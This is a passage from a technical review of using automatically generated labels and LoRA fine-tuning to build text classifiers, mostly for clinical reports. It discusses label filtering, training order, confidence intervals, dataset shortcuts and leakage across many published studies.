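All the filters based on loss miss errors that the teacher makes every time, because nothing in the training data contradicts them. A few correct labels can reveal such errors. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use such labels to train a small network that predicts whether the teacher is right. They run the teacher on questions with known answers, record its internal vector for the last token of each answer, and mark the answer right or wrong. The small network learns to predict the mark from the vector. It then scores the teacher's answers to new questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

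In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, which answered 53 per cent of the questions in five multiple-choice tests correctly, was the teacher that labelled training data for larger models. The researchers tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA at rank 16. Its accuracy was 77.3 per cent before tuning, 83.8 with a random selection of the teacher's labels, 84.9 with the most trusted ones and 85.2 with correct labels. For OLMo2-7B, with a teacher from its own family, the figures were 65.1, 69.3, 73.7 and 73.8. Using the most trusted labels instead of a random selection therefore added 4.4 percentage points for OLMo2-7B, compared with 1.1 for Qwen3-8B.

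These results relied on training the small network on about 100,000 questions with known answers. On chess puzzles, the network scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 76 per cent of the time after training on 100 examples, 84 per cent after 1,000 and 96 per cent after 50,000. The known answers can come from a different test in the same format, but a network trained on chess puzzles was right only 56 per cent of the time on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 50. It also gave easier puzzles higher scores, so the student model may be trained on fewer of the hard cases it most needs to learn.

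The method requires access to the teacher's internal vectors, so it doesn't work with keyword rules or with commercial models that release only their answers. The user also has to decide how many labels to keep. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers used the correct answers to set that number, which isn't possible when the answers are unknown. For real use, they suggest checking a sample of n labels above a candidate threshold and calculating

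r + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where r is the share of wrong labels in the sample. For a threshold fixed in advance, the true share of wrong labels above it is no higher than this with a probability of at least 1 − δ. To be 95 per cent sure that at most a tenth of the kept labels are wrong, a hospital would need 150 expert-checked labels above the threshold without a single error among them. In the researchers' own example, the chosen threshold kept only 16 per cent of the labels. At that rate, an expert would have to label about 930 reports to find 150 above the threshold, in addition to those used to train the network.

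## Do automatic labels add anything to a small expert-labelled set?

A hospital with a few hundred reports labelled by a radiologist can leave out its automatic labels instead of repairing them. Automatic labels help most when a group has only a handful of expert-labelled texts. With about a thousand expert labels, they have added little or nothing, and in one study the model seems to have got worse at rare classes. Automatic labels also help more when the model trains on them first and on the expert labels afterwards.

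### Three answers from one experiment

After refusing to train on the techniques that cross-reference tables assign to software flaws, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tested whether a language model could supply better labels. Their expert set held 1,207 flaws that analysts at MITRE, the organisation behind ATT&CK, had matched to techniques by hand. They kept 121 for testing and trained RoBERTa-base on the rest with full fine-tuning. The model reads a flaw's description and picks the matching techniques from a list of 57. Their main score was recall@5, the share of a flaw's expert-assigned techniques that appear among the model's five highest-ranked suggestions.

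The labeller was Qwen3.5-122B, a large open model. Its micro-F1 against the experts was 0.39 on the 121 test flaws, compared with 0.47 in a first trial on 30 flaws. Some of the disagreement may arise because experts also differ on which techniques a flaw makes possible. But RoBERTa trained on the expert labels scored 0.41, so the labeller was no better than the model its labels were meant to improve.

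The researchers compared training on expert labels alone with training on expert labels plus 297 flaws labelled by Qwen. They ran the comparison three times, and the table shows recall@5.

| Comparison | Expert labels only | With 297 automatic labels | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seed | 0.683 | 0.633 | Harmful |
| Five seeds | 0.641 | 0.670 | Helpful |
| Five seeds, repeated later | 0.682 | 0.670 | No gain |

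The gain in the second comparison looked convincing because it was more than twice its standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be off by chance. When the researchers repeated the comparison, the model with the extra labels scored 0.670 again, but the model trained on expert labels alone scored much higher than before.

They traced the problem to how they chose the final model. Training took 40 passes through the data, and the software kept the version with the best macro-F1 on the test flaws. Late in training, recall@5 moved between 0.62 and 0.70 from pass to pass, so the reported score depended on which pass was selected. Fixing the seed didn't help, because small rounding differences between runs can still change the selection. Three runs with the same seed, data, code and hardware gave 0.636, 0.683 and 0.685.

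This noise may not fully explain why the two five-seed averages for expert labels alone, 0.641 and 0.682, differ. The gap is more than three times the standard error implied by the spread between runs, which would rarely happen by chance, so something else may have changed between the two sessions. Repeating the whole comparison exposed the error, but running more seeds in the first session might not have.

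### Expert labels kept helping and automatic ones did not

For the final test, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy held back a tenth of the expert-labelled training flaws for validation, used them to choose the best training pass, and used the test flaws only once. They also trained on smaller parts of the expert set, and added a new batch of 984 flaws labelled by Qwen. The scores are averages over five seeds.

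| Training data | Recall@5 | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 243 expert-labelled flaws | 0.556 | – | 0.114 |
| 972 expert-labelled flaws | 0.673 | 0.410 | 0.177 |
| 972 expert and 297 automatic | 0.655 | 0.404 | 0.169 |
| 972 expert and 984 automatic | 0.651 | 0.427 | 0.151 |

Every score rose each time the researchers added expert labels. The last 250 or so raised recall@5 by 0.017, while adding 297 automatic labels lowered it by 0.018. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but the rise from 0.556 to 0.673 is too large for that.

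Adding 984 automatic labels raised micro-F1 slightly but lowered macro-F1 by nearly three standard errors. With ModernBERT-base, micro-F1 also rose, from 0.416 to 0.450, while macro-F1 fell from 0.180 to 0.152. The extra labels seem to have made the models better at common techniques but worse at the rare ones, where the researchers had hoped for improvement. For one test flaw, an expert-assigned technique with only five training examples dropped from 18th to 32nd in the model's ranking.

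However, part of the fall in macro-F1 may come from the scoring. The model learns only techniques with at least five training examples, and the automatic labels push more techniques over that threshold. Macro-F1 is then averaged over a longer list with more rare techniques, which can lower it even if the model does equally well on the original 57. With 243 expert-labelled flaws, macro-F1 was 0.114 when the list was fixed and 0.282 when it shrank along with the training set. The researchers kept the list fixed when they varied the number of expert labels, but not when they added automatic ones.

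### Comparing the teacher with a model trained on expert labels

Before adding automatic labels, a hospital can compare the score of the teacher, the model that produces them, with the score of a model trained only on the hospital's expert labels. If the teacher scores lower, a model trained on its labels will learn many mistakes that it would not otherwise have made. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used this comparison as a reference point, and results from two other studies mostly fit this pattern.

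Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, trained models to recognise tweets that name a concrete security threat. They had 1,497 tweets labelled by security experts, and used Llama-3.3-70B to label 11,451 more for less than US $0.70. They fine-tuned four BERT-like models already trained on security texts, using expert labels, automatic labels or a mix of both.

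Hsu and Roberts (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Knowledge-free Weak Supervision*, trained PubMedBERT, a BERT model for biomedical text, to mark passages in clinical notes. They used between 3 and 50 expert-labelled notes, plus labels that Llama-2-13B produced for the rest of the training collection after being trained on the same few notes. PubMedBERT makes it practical to label large archives. They estimated that labelling about 60,000 hospital discharge summaries would take Llama 727 days on one graphics processor and PubMedBERT 18 hours.

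The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The tweet scores are averages over the four models, and the teacher's score comes from a different sample of tweets.

| Task | Expert-labelled training data | Model trained on expert labels only | Teacher | Model trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques for software flaws | 972 flaws | 41.0 | 39.2 | 42.7 |
| Security tweets | 1,497 tweets | 94.7 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
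| Clinical events | 3 notes | 59.5 | 74.2 | 77.7 |
| Dates and times | 3 notes | 27.5 | 60.5 | 75.4 |
| Identifying details | 3 notes | 30.8 | 59.0 | 63.4 |
| Drugs and side effects | 3 notes | 65.6 | 62.5 | 77.5 |

The teacher's labels matched the experts' far better on tweets than on software flaws, but they didn't improve most of the tweet models, because the expert labels alone already gave a better classifier. Adding the automatic labels lowered the scores of three models. SecRoBERTa, which had the lowest score with expert labels alone, rose from 93.5 to 93.9. Automatic labels made up 88 per cent of the mixture, so they could easily outweigh the expert ones.

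Automatic labels would still be useful to a group with no expert labels to train on. Training on the 11,451 automatic labels alone gave an average F1 of 92.9, less than two points below the 1,497 expert labels. With only 1,497 automatic labels, the average was 91.6, so using nearly eight times as many closed about two-fifths of the gap with the expert labels. These scores are probably higher than they would be on ordinary tweets, because Kurniawan and colleagues removed the 103 tweets on which their two annotators disagreed, including any that would have been in the test set.

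A group in this position could also prompt the large model directly. Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Annotator*, used 50 labelled examples to guide a large model as it labelled restaurant reviews, then trained a small model on those labels. The small model cost less to run but scored slightly lower, with an F1 of 49.9 compared with 51.1 for prompting the large model Gemma-3-27B.

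On clinical notes, the automatic labels helped a lot because PubMedBERT had so little else to learn from. Even three notes contain many labels, though, since a typical note has between 18 and 147 marked passages, depending on the task. With ten expert-labelled notes, adding the automatic labels raised scores by between 4.7 and 16.8 points over PubMedBERT alone. With 50 notes, it lowered the score on dates and times by 1.3 points. Hsu and Roberts also picked the expert notes whose number of marked passages was closest to the median of the whole collection, which a hospital couldn't do without labelling the whole collection first.

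Finding drugs and side effects is an exception to the pattern. The teacher scored lower than PubMedBERT trained on three expert-labelled notes, yet the model that learned from both beat each of them by about 12 points or more. One likely reason is that Hsu and Roberts trained PubMedBERT on the automatic labels first and the expert labels afterwards, instead of mixing the two.

### Automatic labels first, expert labels second

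Training order matters where the two kinds of label conflict. Suppose 100 training reports contain the phrase "cannot exclude pneumonia". Software has labelled 90 of them "absent", and a radiologist has labelled the other ten "possible". If the hospital trains on all 100 together, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "possible" a probability of 0.1. If it trains on the software's labels first and the radiologist's second, the first stage pushes that probability towards 0 and the second pushes it up towards 1, because every label for this phrase in the second stage is "possible".

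Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested two-stage training on eight public datasets, including news topics, film reviews and relations between chemicals and proteins. They used ordinary fine-tuning to train RoBERTa-base on automatic labels, which came mostly from simple rules, then continued on a small set of correct labels. This worked as well as or better than more elaborate methods that reweight suspect labels or train the model on its own confident answers, even when those methods also had a second stage on correct labels. The other ways they tried of combining the two kinds of label did considerably worse.

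The first stage helped less as the number of correct labels grew. With 50 correct examples per class, or 500 sentences for entity recognition, training on the automatic labels first improved the score by less than 1 per cent on six of the eight datasets. A hospital labelling ten findings might get 50 correct examples of each common finding but not of each rare one, so the first stage could still help with the rare findings if the teacher recognises them well. The software-flaw experiment suggests it may not. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy didn't try training in two stages, which might have reduced the damage to rare techniques.

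Zhu and colleagues also varied which correctly labelled examples they used in the second stage. Examples whose correct label contradicted the rule's label helped most. Scores were highest when about half of the correct labels agreed with the rules, and dropped substantially when more than 70 per cent did. A rule with 80 per cent accuracy would agree with the correct labels on about 80 per cent of a random sample, so a hospital should probably ask its radiologist to label more of the reports where the rules are likely to fail, such as those with "exclude" or "R/O". These reports should be used only for training, because a test set chosen this way would misstate the model's accuracy on ordinary reports.

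### Should expert labels go into training or validation?

Many methods for learning from automatic labels were developed using hundreds or thousands of correct labels as validation data, although the methods appear to need none. When Zhu and colleagues simply trained RoBERTa on the validation sets of the eight datasets, it beat the more elaborate methods in almost every case.

They then replaced the correct validation labels with rule-based ones. None of the methods did much better than the rules, and choosing settings on these labels worked no better than choosing them at random. With randomly flipped labels on AG News, faulty validation data had worked almost as well as correct data. But when the same rules label the validation set, models that reproduce the rules' mistakes score best.

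A small number of correct labels was enough to change the comparison. The researchers trained one group of models, including some with LoRA, directly on the correct labels. COSINE, one of the best methods for learning from automatic labels, used the same correct labels only for validation. With ten correct examples per class, LoRA beat COSINE on three of the four text classification tasks. On the fourth, AG News, COSINE was still about 1 per cent ahead of LoRA with 20 examples per class, though inserted layers beat it. With fewer than five examples per class, COSINE did better than direct training. In entity recognition, direct training needed 50 correctly labelled sentences on one dataset and 400 on another to catch up with COSINE, which is 0.3 per cent of the number of automatically labelled sentences that COSINE learned from.

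In these tests, LoRA and the other directly trained models had no validation data. The researchers fixed the settings in advance and trained for 6,000 steps, and overfitting to the correct labels didn't harm the results. A hospital can't count on settings fixed in advance working as well, since LoRA lost several points in the safety experiment when the learning rate was wrong. The hospital can hold back part of its expert labels to choose a learning rate and a number of training steps, then train the final model on all of its expert labels with those settings.

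### Labels on which several models agree

Another way to improve automatic labels is to have several models label each text and keep only the texts on which they all agree. How well this works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each get a fifth of yes-or-no labels wrong, independently of one another. All three are right on 51.2 per cent of the texts and wrong on 0.8 per cent, so only 1.5 per cent of the labels they agree on are wrong. Suppose instead that a tenth of the texts contain wording that misleads all three models, and that each model still gets a fifth of the other texts wrong independently. They then agree on 56.8 per cent of the texts, and 18.9 per cent of those labels are wrong. Large language models share much of their training data, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

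Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, used this kind of filter in accounting. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a passage from a company's accounts satisfied a given accounting rule. The three models agreed on 56 per cent of 20,000 pairs of rule and passage, and judged that the rule applied in 4,930 of these. Accounting analysts labelled the pairs on which the models disagreed, and found 2,308 where the rule applied. The researchers then trained a BERT model to find the right passages for a rule, once with the 4,930 consensus pairs and once with 1,616 of the 2,308 that the analysts found.

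Neither set was clearly better. Human labels did slightly better for rules that also appeared in the training data, and consensus labels did slightly better for new rules. In the version with the largest difference, the model found a right passage among its first 15 suggestions for 12 of 25 new rules when trained on consensus labels and for 8 when trained on human ones. The confidence intervals overlapped, and the researchers conclude that consensus labels are a practical alternative to expert ones. However, with only 25 new rules, the test couldn't have detected even a fairly large difference.

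The two sets also contained different pairs. The consensus set was three times as large and included the easy pairs. The analysts labelled only the disputed ones, where their own agreement was modest (κ = 0.39 on a sample that several of them labelled). Akasukpe and colleagues didn't train a model on the two sets together, so their study doesn't show whether consensus labels add anything to expert ones.

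It does show two weaknesses of relying on several models. One biased model can make a majority vote less accurate than a single model. GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" for 95.5 per cent of the disputed pairs, and the vote of all three models scored a weighted F1 (an average over classes in proportion to their size) of 67.1, below the 71.3 that Gemini scored alone. Requiring all three to agree reduces this problem, but when they agree on "not complied", GPT-4.1's answer adds little evidence. Keeping only the pairs on which the models agree also removes rare cases. Compliant pairs made up 4.9 per cent of the agreed pairs and 10.3 per cent of the disputed pairs that the analysts labelled. A hospital that filters its reports this way should send the disputed ones to its radiologist, because they are likely to contain more of the rare findings and more of the teacher's errors.

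A stronger model can also check the labels of a weaker one. In *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (Macalaba, Solatorio and colleagues, 2026), a small model marked possible references to datasets in humanitarian and development reports, and GPT-4o reviewed each one. In the World Bank's project documents, GPT-4o rejected 145 of 203 candidates, and half of those rejected were project titles. The researchers then retrained the small model on the accepted candidates and on synthetic examples. On 1,706 passages with human-checked labels, the retrained model reached a precision of 74.1 per cent and a recall of 70.5 per cent. They reported no scores for a model trained on the unreviewed candidates or on human labels, so the effect of the review is unknown. This kind of review also can't recover references that the small model missed.

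### The missing comparison with LoRA

Apart from the LoRA tests on small sets of correct labels, this evidence comes mostly from ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-like models. However, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE-AD*, used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B to find sentences in clinical notes that describe signs of Alzheimer's disease, using both expert and automatic labels. Two medical professionals, supervised by physicians, labelled 11,571 such sentences from the notes of 76 patients. The researchers added sentences from *Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models* (2024), some taken from hospital records and labelled by a language model, others written by GPT-4 to fit a given label.

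The tuned Llama model reached an F1 of 0.81, and an older combination of three BERT-like models reached 0.77. Since Li and colleagues didn't report a Llama model trained on the expert labels alone, the gain could come entirely from the larger model. A hospital can test this by training one adapter on its expert labels and another on the automatic labels followed by the expert ones, with several seeds for each, and comparing them on expert-labelled validation reports.

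## How well do tuned models do on held-out expert-labelled data, and how firm are the scores?

On test data from the same source as the training data, models tuned with LoRA often match the reference labels about as well as a second trained annotator does, and usually far better than the untuned model. But most of these test sets have at most a few hundred texts, so a difference of two or three points between methods may be chance. Scores also tend to drop on data from a second hospital or dataset, by anywhere from a few points to half the score or more.

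### Cancer reports

*Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA to tune Llama-3.1 8B to fill in research databases from four kinds of report: breast pathology, kidney pathology, prostate scans, and bone marrow biopsies from a study of myelodysplastic syndrome, a group of blood cancers. A report counted as correct only if the model got every field right. For a breast report, the fields included the tissue examined, the diagnosis and the type of cancer on each side.

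Medical students trained by senior physicians labelled the first three sets, and a haematologist labelled the bone marrow set. Another medical student then labelled each test set independently. The table shows the percentage of test reports with every field correct.

| Reports | Training reports | Test reports | Llama untuned | Llama tuned | GPT-4, prompted | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
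| Breast | 391 | 294 | 42.9 | 91.5 | 84.0 | 75.5 |
| Kidney | 95 | 72 | 75.0 | 87.5 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| Prostate | 172 | 130 | 28.5 | 91.5 | 93.1 | 83.1 |
| Bone marrow | 289 | 218 | 76.6 | 89.4 | 86.7 | 85.8 |

The tuned model scored higher than the second annotator on all four sets, but this doesn't show that it reads reports better, because the first annotator's labels were the answer key. If the first annotator also labelled the training reports, the model could have learned that person's habits, an advantage the second annotator didn't have. Much of the gap on breast reports comes from one field, the tissue examined, where the model scored 99.0 and the second annotator 87.8. Annotators often overlooked lymph nodes mentioned deep in long reports. Liu and colleagues attributed about 49 per cent of the disagreements between annotators to human error and 39 per cent to ambiguous reports.

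They also conclude that 100 or fewer training reports are enough, because the tuned model matched the second annotator with 100 breast, 95 kidney, 43 prostate and 72 bone marrow reports. These counts leave out the validation reports they used to write the prompts and choose the settings, which numbered 293 for breast alone. A group that skipped this step could get very poor results, because the average score fell from 89.3 at a learning rate of 0.0001 to 80.3 at a tenth of that rate and 5.0 at ten times that rate.

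### Psychiatric notes, stroke records and discharge summaries

Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, used LoRA with 4-bit weights to tune 11 open models on 1,477 Spanish-language notes from a psychiatric hospital in Colombia. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist had marked 136 concepts in the notes, such as guilt and delusions, and they settled their disagreements on the 358 test notes together. The untuned models scored a macro-F1 between 0.20 and 0.60, and at most 0.74 with five examples of each concept in the prompt. The tuned models scored between 0.75 and 0.86.

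Part of this gain may come from the difference in task format. The untuned models answered a separate yes-or-no question about each concept, and most gave too many yes answers, whereas the tuned models listed all the concepts in a note at once. The scores measure whether a model finds mentions of a concept. A note that rules out delusions still mentions them, so a macro-F1 of 0.86 doesn't mean the model identifies patients' symptoms that well.

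A hand-built pattern-matching program scored 0.85 on the 88 concepts it covered, as good as most of the tuned models. It did better than all of them on cocaine and on electroconvulsive therapy, which the notes name in only two or three ways. The tuned models did better where the wording varies, as with changes in weight or memory.

The best-known accuracy figure for stroke records, 97.0 per cent, includes corrections made after the tuned model gave its first answers. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) report it in *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*. They used LoRA to tune Llama 3 8B on 450 Korean neurology records to extract facts such as earlier strokes, high blood pressure and the severity score. Two clinicians agreed on the correct answers for the 1,166 test records. The model's first answers were 64.9 per cent correct. Rules that catch impossible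 values raised accuracy to 74.8 per cent, and asking the model to recheck its answers against passages from the note raised it to 86.0 per cent. Accuracy reached 97.0 per cent after clinicians reviewed 289 of the records.

The reviewers' corrections can explain at most 6.5 of those 11 points, because they found errors in 76 records, or 6.5 per cent of the test set. The researchers also used the errors to train the adapter further, which may account for the rest, but in that case the model had trained on some of its own test records. They report no score for the untuned Llama, so the contribution of tuning is unknown.

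Hudson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, tuned Llama 4 Scout with LoRA to judge whether sections of a discharge summary are "perfect". More than twenty clinicians had graded 1,876 summaries, and the researchers kept a tenth of them, about 188, for testing. The table compares the model's accuracy with the accuracy of always answering "perfect", which we estimate by assuming that the test set has the same mix of grades as the whole collection.

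| Section | Tuned model | Always "perfect" |
|---|---|---|
| Actions for the family doctor | 93.2% | 69.5% |
| Advice for patients and carers | 91.7% | 59.7% |
| Medication changes | 85.4% | 90.3% |

The model clearly learned something about the first two sections. On medication changes it seems to do worse than the trivial program, but the published figures for this section don't fit together. The model reportedly recognised 97.1 per cent of the perfect texts and 73.0 per cent of the others. If 90 per cent of the texts were perfect, its accuracy would be about 95 per cent, and it would be 85.4 per cent only if about half were perfect. The researchers had balanced the training data by adding machine-paraphrased copies of imperfect texts. Some of these copies may have been included in the scoring, although the researchers write that they left the test set unchanged. They didn't test the untuned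 model.

### Court rulings and invented amounts

Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, used QLoRA at rank 8 to extract disability percentages and compensation amounts from Argentine rulings on traffic accidents. The model read passages that software had selected as most likely to contain the answer. The test set had 30 rulings with 120 answers. LLaMA-2 70B improved from about 60 per cent (the paper gives both 61.7 and 58.9) to 79.4. The newer and much smaller LLaMA-3 8B scored 76.6 without tuning, and tuning added only 2.7 points even when the researchers gave it the right passages.

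A model may invent an answer when the selected passage doesn't contain one. The researchers tested this on 90 passages that they knew lacked the amount or percentage in question. Tuning raised the number of correct responses by 43 (47.8 percentage points) for LLaMA-2 7B, which had often invented answers, and by 7 (7.8 points) for the 70B version, which had rarely done so.

Training data can also encourage a model to make up answers. The researchers' first training set had 1,120 examples, some of which asked for an answer that the passage didn't contain. Training on these examples rewards a model for producing a number without evidence. Removing them left only 861 examples, but accuracy rose by 9.4 points.

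### Ninety correct answers out of 100

Suppose a tuned model labels 90 of 100 test reports correctly. Its accuracy on all similar reports could be higher or lower, because another 100 reports would have given a somewhat different score. Wilson's formula gives a range for the true accuracy:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the share of correct answers in the test, n is the number of test reports, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 100, the top of the fraction is 0.9192 ± 0.0619 and the bottom is 1.0384, so the interval runs from 82.6 to 94.5 per cent. If many researchers repeated the test on fresh reports, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true accuracy.

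Suppose a new method gets 92 of the 100 reports right. Its interval is 85.0 to 95.9 per cent, which overlaps almost entirely with the first. Overlap alone doesn't settle whether the new method is better, because both models read the same reports. A fairer comparison looks only at the reports where one is right and the other wrong. In the best case for the new method, there are two such reports and it wins both. But if two equally good models differed on two reports, one of them would win both half the time, so a two-point gain on 100 reports can never be convincing. Even if it lost none, the new method would have to win at least six reports before chance became an unlikely explanation, since if equally good models differed on six, one of them would win all six only about 3 per cent of the time.

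Each model is usually right on some reports that the other gets wrong. If the new method were right on 5 per cent of reports where the old one is wrong, and wrong on 3 per cent where the old one is right, a test would need about 1,570 reports to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the two-point gain. None of the tests in medicine or law described so far is that large.

On Liu and colleagues' kidney reports, the tuned model got 63 of 72 right, the second annotator 60 and GPT-4 58. The researchers call the tuned model "non-inferior" to the annotator, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. They based the margin on the difference each test set was large enough to detect. It was 5.9 points for the bone marrow reports but 13.5 for the kidney reports, where a model 10 points worse than the annotator would still have been within the margin.

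Wilson's formula works for accuracy but not for F1, which isn't a simple share of correct answers. Researchers usually estimate F1's uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw thousands of new test sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and measure how much the score varies. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* (Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Japanese primary-care notes, drawing whole patients because notes on the same patient resemble each other. The researchers used QLoRA to tune Gemma 2 27B on 500 notes and tested it on 151 notes that physicians had labelled. The tuned model reached a macro-F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.875 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 18 examples in its prompt. The interval for the difference ran from −0.035 to 0.140, which includes zero, so the researchers rightly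 treat the two as indistinguishable.

These intervals account only for chance in the choice of test texts, not for variation between training seeds. They assume that the test labels are correct and that future texts will come from the same source.

### Later years and other hospitals

*Validation is not enough* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of test. Internal validation uses held-out data from the same source as the training data, temporal validation uses a later period in the same health system, and external validation uses a different institution. All the scores above come from internal validation.

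Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, used LoRA to tune small models on 1,064 neck scan reports from 2017. They then tested the models on 7,503 reports from the same hospital, dated 2018 to 2022. A neuroradiologist oversaw the labelling. The models had to name which of eight places in the neck had a fresh fracture. Over five seeds, Gemma-3-4B averaged a macro-F1 of 0.885, compared with 0.669 before tuning. Gemma-3-12B improved less, from 0.901 to 0.921.

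The tuned 4B model's score averaged 0.871 across 90-day periods, with a standard deviation of 0.062. Some of this variation may come from changes at the hospital, where the patients' ages, the fracture rate and the vocabulary of the reports all shifted. Chance probably also plays a large part. Only 71 of the 7,503 test reports described a fracture of the third vertebra, or about four per 90-day period, so a single missed fracture can change the score noticeably.

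Tuning also changed the kind of mistakes Gemma-3-4B made. It missed 3.2 per cent of the reports with a fracture before tuning and 6.3 per cent afterwards, while false alarms fell from 6.6 to 1.3 per cent of the reports without a fracture. Macro-F1 improved a lot, but a trauma unit might prefer the untuned model because it missed fewer fractures.

Frydman-Gani and colleagues also tested their tuned models on 309 notes from a second Colombian psychiatric hospital, labelled by the same clinicians. The table shows macro-F1 for six of the eleven models on the 97 concepts that occurred often enough in both test sets.

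| Model | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-small (24B) | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Aya-35B | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Scores generally fell less for larger models at the second hospital. Llama3-8B and Mixtral scored the same at the first hospital but were 0.11 apart at the second, so an internal test can't show which model will transfer better. Most of the loss was in recall. Qwen2.5-7B's precision fell from 0.89 to 0.82 and its recall from 0.76 to 0.58, which suggests it missed wordings it hadn't seen in training. The loss could well be larger at a hospital in another country. The two hospitals' test notes also included different sections, which may have affected the scores.

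Large models may also transfer better to new data than BERT models. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) compares the two on finding medical terms in clinical notes. On notes like those used for training, the tuned large model had an F1 of 0.865 and BERT had 0.807. On two outside collections, the large model scored 0.852 and 0.863, while BERT scored 0.692 and 0.768. The gap on the first test is small enough that someone who saw only that result might reasonably choose BERT because it is cheaper to run.

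In other cases, a tuned model does worse on new data than an untuned one. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tuned with LoRA to rate the quality of radiology reports. On the collection it was tuned for, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.578 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.445 for untuned GPT-4.1-mini. On a second collection of reports, the tuned model's correlation fell to 0.185, below GPT-4.1-mini's 0.359.

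Kim, Kim and Choi haven't tested their stroke system at another hospital. They cite earlier evidence that models built at one institution can lose more than 20 per cent of their accuracy at another, and that training on 100 to 250 local documents can recover much of the loss. A hospital that borrows an adapter from another should therefore test it on its own labelled reports before using it.

### A shortcut in a test of medical claims

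A model can also score well by exploiting an accident in how its dataset was built. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (Kumar, 2026) gives a clear example. The task is to decide whether evidence supports a medical claim, refutes it, or doesn't give enough information. Kumar used QLoRA at rank 16 to tune three small models on 1,008 examples from SciFact, which contains claims written by experts, and separately on 1,008 examples from HealthVer, which is based on the public's health questions. Kumar then tested each tuned model on 450 SciFact examples and 1,823 HealthVer examples. The table shows macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, with untuned GPT-4o for comparison.

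| Training data | Test data | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-4o, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | SciFact | 88.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| SciFact | HealthVer | 44.4 | 36.0 | 43.2 | 53.2 |
| HealthVer | HealthVer | 65.2 | 65.1 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| HealthVer | SciFact | 69.3 | 59.2 | 37.9 | 85.6 |

In SciFact, the evidence field was empty in all 243 training examples labelled "not enough information" and filled in every other example. A model could learn to give this label whenever the field was empty, without reading the claim. All three tuned models scored a perfect F1 of 100 on this class. In HealthVer, examples with this label do have evidence, but it is inconclusive, so the shortcut fails. Mistral's F1 on the class fell to 20.1. A BERT model that Kumar had tuned on SciFact gave the label only once in HealthVer, although it was the correct label for 727 test examples.

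Kumar concludes that the shortcut caused the collapse because Mistral did much better when transferring from HealthVer to SciFact than in the other direction. The overall scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, and the near-disappearance of one label is better evidence. HealthVer is harder for every model, including GPT-4o, which was trained on neither dataset. Compared with a Mistral model trained on the target dataset, the transferred model scored 21 points lower in one direction and 19 points lower in the other. Qwen also transferred badly from HealthVer to SciFact.

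The shortcut also distorts the comparison with GPT-4o on SciFact itself. Mistral's lead of 2.8 points comes entirely from the class with the empty fields. On the other two classes, its average F1 was 82.6 and GPT-4o's was 87.3. The overall lead could also easily be chance, since Mistral was right on 48 examples that GPT-4o got wrong, and GPT-4o was right on 40 that Mistral got wrong (p = 0.46). Kumar reports this test but still presents the tuned model as beating GPT-4o.

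An engineer can look for such accidents by training a very basic classifier on features that shouldn't matter, such as the length of a report, the clinic it came from or whether a field is empty. If that classifier does well on the test set, a tuned model may also be able to score well by using those features. A hospital might find, for example, that most of its normal reports come from one clinic with its own template.

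### The same patient on both sides of the split

Doctors often copy passages from a patient's earlier notes into new ones. If a patient's notes are split between the training and test sets, the model may recognise the copied wording and repeat the label it learned. Yoshihara and colleagues avoided this by keeping all of each patient's notes in the same set.

Frydman-Gani and colleagues split their notes to balance the concepts. Their 2,000 notes come from 1,821 patients, so some patients may have notes in both the test set and the training or validation data. At most 358 notes can belong to patients with more than one, so at most roughly 15 per cent of the test notes would share a patient with a training or validation note. If a model scored 95 per cent on those notes and 80 per cent on the rest, its overall score would be 82.3 per cent instead of 80. That bias is small compared with the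 gains they report from tuning, but it is as large as many of the differences between methods.

The same problem can arise with documents that aren't about patients, such as two versions of a contract or several rulings that quote the same passage. Splitting by document family, author or date is safer than splitting by individual text.

### Test labels that began as a model's suggestions

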